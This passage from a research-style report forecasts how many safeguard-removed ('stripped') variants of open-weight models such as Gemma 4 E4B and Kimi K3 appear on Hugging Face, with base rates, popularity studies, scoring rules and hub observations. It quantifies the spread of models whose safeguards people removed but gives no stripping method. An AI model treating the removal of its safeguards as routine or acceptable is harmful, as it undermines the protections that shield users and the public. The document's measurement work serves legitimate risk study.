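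Likes come closest to exponential decay. Qwen3.8-27B received about two-thirds of its first three months' likes in the first month. A curve that fits likes can be badly wrong for derivatives or downloads, so forecasters have to choose a curve for each measure they predict.

### Forecasts from the first days

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their forecasts in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*. They used 24 periods of at least ten days when one of 12 well-known language models was on Hugging Face's trending list. They predicted the daily likes for the second five days from those in the first five.

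The method generates 100 possible futures for each model from its early likes, the histories of similar models, and basic facts such as the model's maker and size. Its predictions of daily likes were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The Bass model did worst of the five methods compared, typically off by a factor of about 1.8.

This is weak evidence against the Bass model as a description of how derivatives spread. Likes behave differently from derivatives, and a trending period can begin long after release, when the slow start is over. Every model in the sample was already popular, so the test doesn't show whether anyone could have identified it before it became popular. Five days is also a very short horizon compared with the year or more that matters for stripped variants.

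When Zhou and colleagues removed the histories of similar models, the average error rose by 13%, compared with 5% when they removed the basic facts. This is the most useful result for longer forecasts because it suggests that how similar models did is a better guide than a model's own description, at least in this small sample. Their method also predicted fewer likes, and with more uncertainty, for models whose users have to accept terms before downloading.

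Wu and colleagues tried to identify popular models from 31 features, such as the length of the model card and the number of files. Given one model from the top 10% by downloads and one from the bottom 80%, their best program ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time. Accuracy fell to around 70% when they trained it on one group of models, such as those for one kind of task, and tested it on another.

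The study classified models rather than forecasting their popularity, because it recorded the features and the downloads on the same day. A long model card may help a model become popular, but developers also write more about models that people already use. The study also left out models less than six months old and those with fewer than two likes. The second rule removed 93% of the models that had met the earlier conditions, including most of the failures a forecaster would need to recognise.

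Early download counts predict a model's rank better than its total downloads. Among the six largest models in Lambert and Brand's table, the three with the most downloads after a week were also the top three after 90 days, and the other three stayed in the same order. But over that period the six models' downloads grew by factors ranging from 12 to 104. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 grew the most, from 100,000 to 10.4 million, and rose from third place to first.

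A month of data helps considerably. Tripling the 30-day total would have predicted the 90-day total to within a factor of 2.5 for all ten models with both totals on record. This rule benefits from hindsight because it was derived from the same ten models, but it shows that a simple rule can do better than a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 52.

Even forecasts based on a model's first 90 days of downloads can be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, the fewest of the six, and Lambert and Brand describe it as underperforming. But in their list from 23 May 2026, it has 16 million downloads and is the fourth most downloaded model of its size. If both figures are right, over 95% of its downloads came after the first 90 days.

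### Extending a trend in stripped models

A forecaster could extend the trend in stripped models as a whole instead of predicting how one family will grow. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new stripped models rose from 42 to 872 a month between April 2023 and March 2025, doubling about every five months. Another year at that rate would have brought it to roughly 4,200 a month.

Instead, 10a Labs found a peak of between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. Lin and colleagues used a wider definition, but probably not by enough to hide a fourfold increase. Extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast, even though a new program had just made stripping models much easier. Nobody could have predicted that change from the earlier figures.

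For original variants, by contrast, a forecast made in October 2025 that producers would keep publishing 89 a month would have been far too low, because they averaged 338 a month over the next four and a half months. A forecast based on recent rates therefore needs a wide range, especially on the high side.

### A worked forecast for two models from 2026

No published forecast exists for stripped variants, but the available base rates allow a rough one. Gemma 4 E4B and Kimi K3 are useful examples because they differ so much in size. E4B has 8 billion weights in total and is designed for laptops and phones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and the reference site cheatsheets.zip dates its release to 31 March 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi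 K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Producers would publish about 1,000 stripped originals in 90 days at a rate of 338 a month. 10a Labs found that 57% of stripped repositories came from Western base models and that 17% of those came from Gemma. Roughly one in ten stripped models is therefore a Gemma variant, or about 98 in 90 days. If 50% to 90% of these use the newest generation, and 15% to 40% of those use E4B, one of five sizes, there would be 7 to 35 E4B variants, with a central estimate of about 20.

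The supply of stripped models has probably grown since early 2026. By May, the number stripped by one common method was ten times its 2024 level, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. Doubling the upper limit to 70 allows for further growth. At around two repackaged copies per original, 20 variants would have about 40 copies.

There is no comparable base rate for Kimi K3. Producers favour models that ordinary computers can run, and very few people have the hardware for one of this size. Storage is less of an obstacle, since the files take up about 1.6 terabytes, which would cost under $20 a month at the lowest price Hugging Face lists. Even so, there will probably be fewer than six stripped variants in 90 days, and there may well be none.

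The chance that a public copy exists after a year depends on the removal rates in the survival model, most of which are guesses. A variant of E4B is likely to have dozens of copies on separate accounts, so removing all of them would probably take a ban across several hubs. For Kimi K3, the chance is about 70%, assuming an 85% chance that somebody publishes a stripped variant within the year, two separate copies that each have a 30% chance of disappearing, and a 10% chance of a complete ban.

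The ranges below are meant to contain the true number 80% of the time:

| Forecast | Gemma 4 E4B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the first stripped variant | 2 (0 to 7) | 25 (5 to more than 90) |
| Stripped originals after 90 days | 20 (7 to 70) | 1 (0 to 5) |
| Repackaged copies after 90 days | 40 (10 to 170) | 1 (0 to 10) |
| Chance that any stripped version is public one year after release | 95% (plausibly 85% to 99%) | 70% (plausibly 50% to 85%) |

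The figures for Kimi K3 are based mostly on judgement. Those for E4B are based on real counts, but also on guesses about how producers divide their attention among a new model's sizes.

### How to score it

The forecasts need rules, set in advance, for what counts. A repository counts as a stripped variant if its page names the base model and states that someone removed its safeguards. The time it took to appear runs from the developer's announcement to the repository's creation date. These rules miss unlabelled variants and any that disappear before someone lists them.

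One standard way to score an 80% range is to add its width to ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, with lower scores being better. Both are measured here on the scale ln(1 + count) because counts vary so widely. The range of 7 to 70 for E4B has a width of 2.2, which is its score if the true number is inside the range. If there were 200 variants, the score would be 12.6. A forecaster could avoid that penalty by giving a range of 1 to 1,000, but would then score 6.2 even if the true number fell inside it.

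The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts of whether a copy will survive. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a copy is still public and 0 if none is. A forecast of 95% therefore scores 0.0025 if a copy survives and 0.90 if none does. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a useful method has to average less than that.

Two models are far too few to judge a forecasting method. With ten independent forecasts and well-calibrated 80% ranges, there is only about a 3% chance that fewer than six ranges will contain the true value, so a result that poor would be a clear sign of overconfidence. The method should also beat a simple alternative, such as predicting the same number of variants that the developer's previous model had after 90 days.

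### What the hub shows so far

A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 includes a stripped variant of Gemma 4 E4B last updated on 6 April, so at least one such variant existed within six days of release. This agrees with the forecast but does not test it, because the listing was public before the forecast was made. The first variant may also have appeared earlier, since the listing shows only when this one was last updated.

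That variant had 437,000 downloads in the past month, while the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection averaged about 5,500 over their whole lifetimes. The ordinary chat version of the largest Gemma 4 model had 9.8 million in the same month, according to Google's *gemma 4* collection. A single stripped variant can therefore attract a substantial audience, and a forecast of how many variants will appear is a poor guide to how many people will download them.

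The available evidence on Kimi K3 concerns copying rather than stripping. By 4 August, eight days after its release, someone other than Moonshot AI had put a copy on Hugging Face in 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. Size evidently does not stop people from republishing a very large model, although copying the files takes far less computing power than altering and testing the model. Very large models can also be popular. Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi K2.5*, which has 1.1 trillion weights, showed 5.35 million downloads in a month.

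The 90-day periods ended on 29 June for Gemma 4 E4B and on 25 October for Kimi K3, so a researcher could already use creation dates to count the surviving variants made in each period. The one-year forecasts can be scored on 31 March 2027 for Gemma and 27 July 2027 for Kimi.
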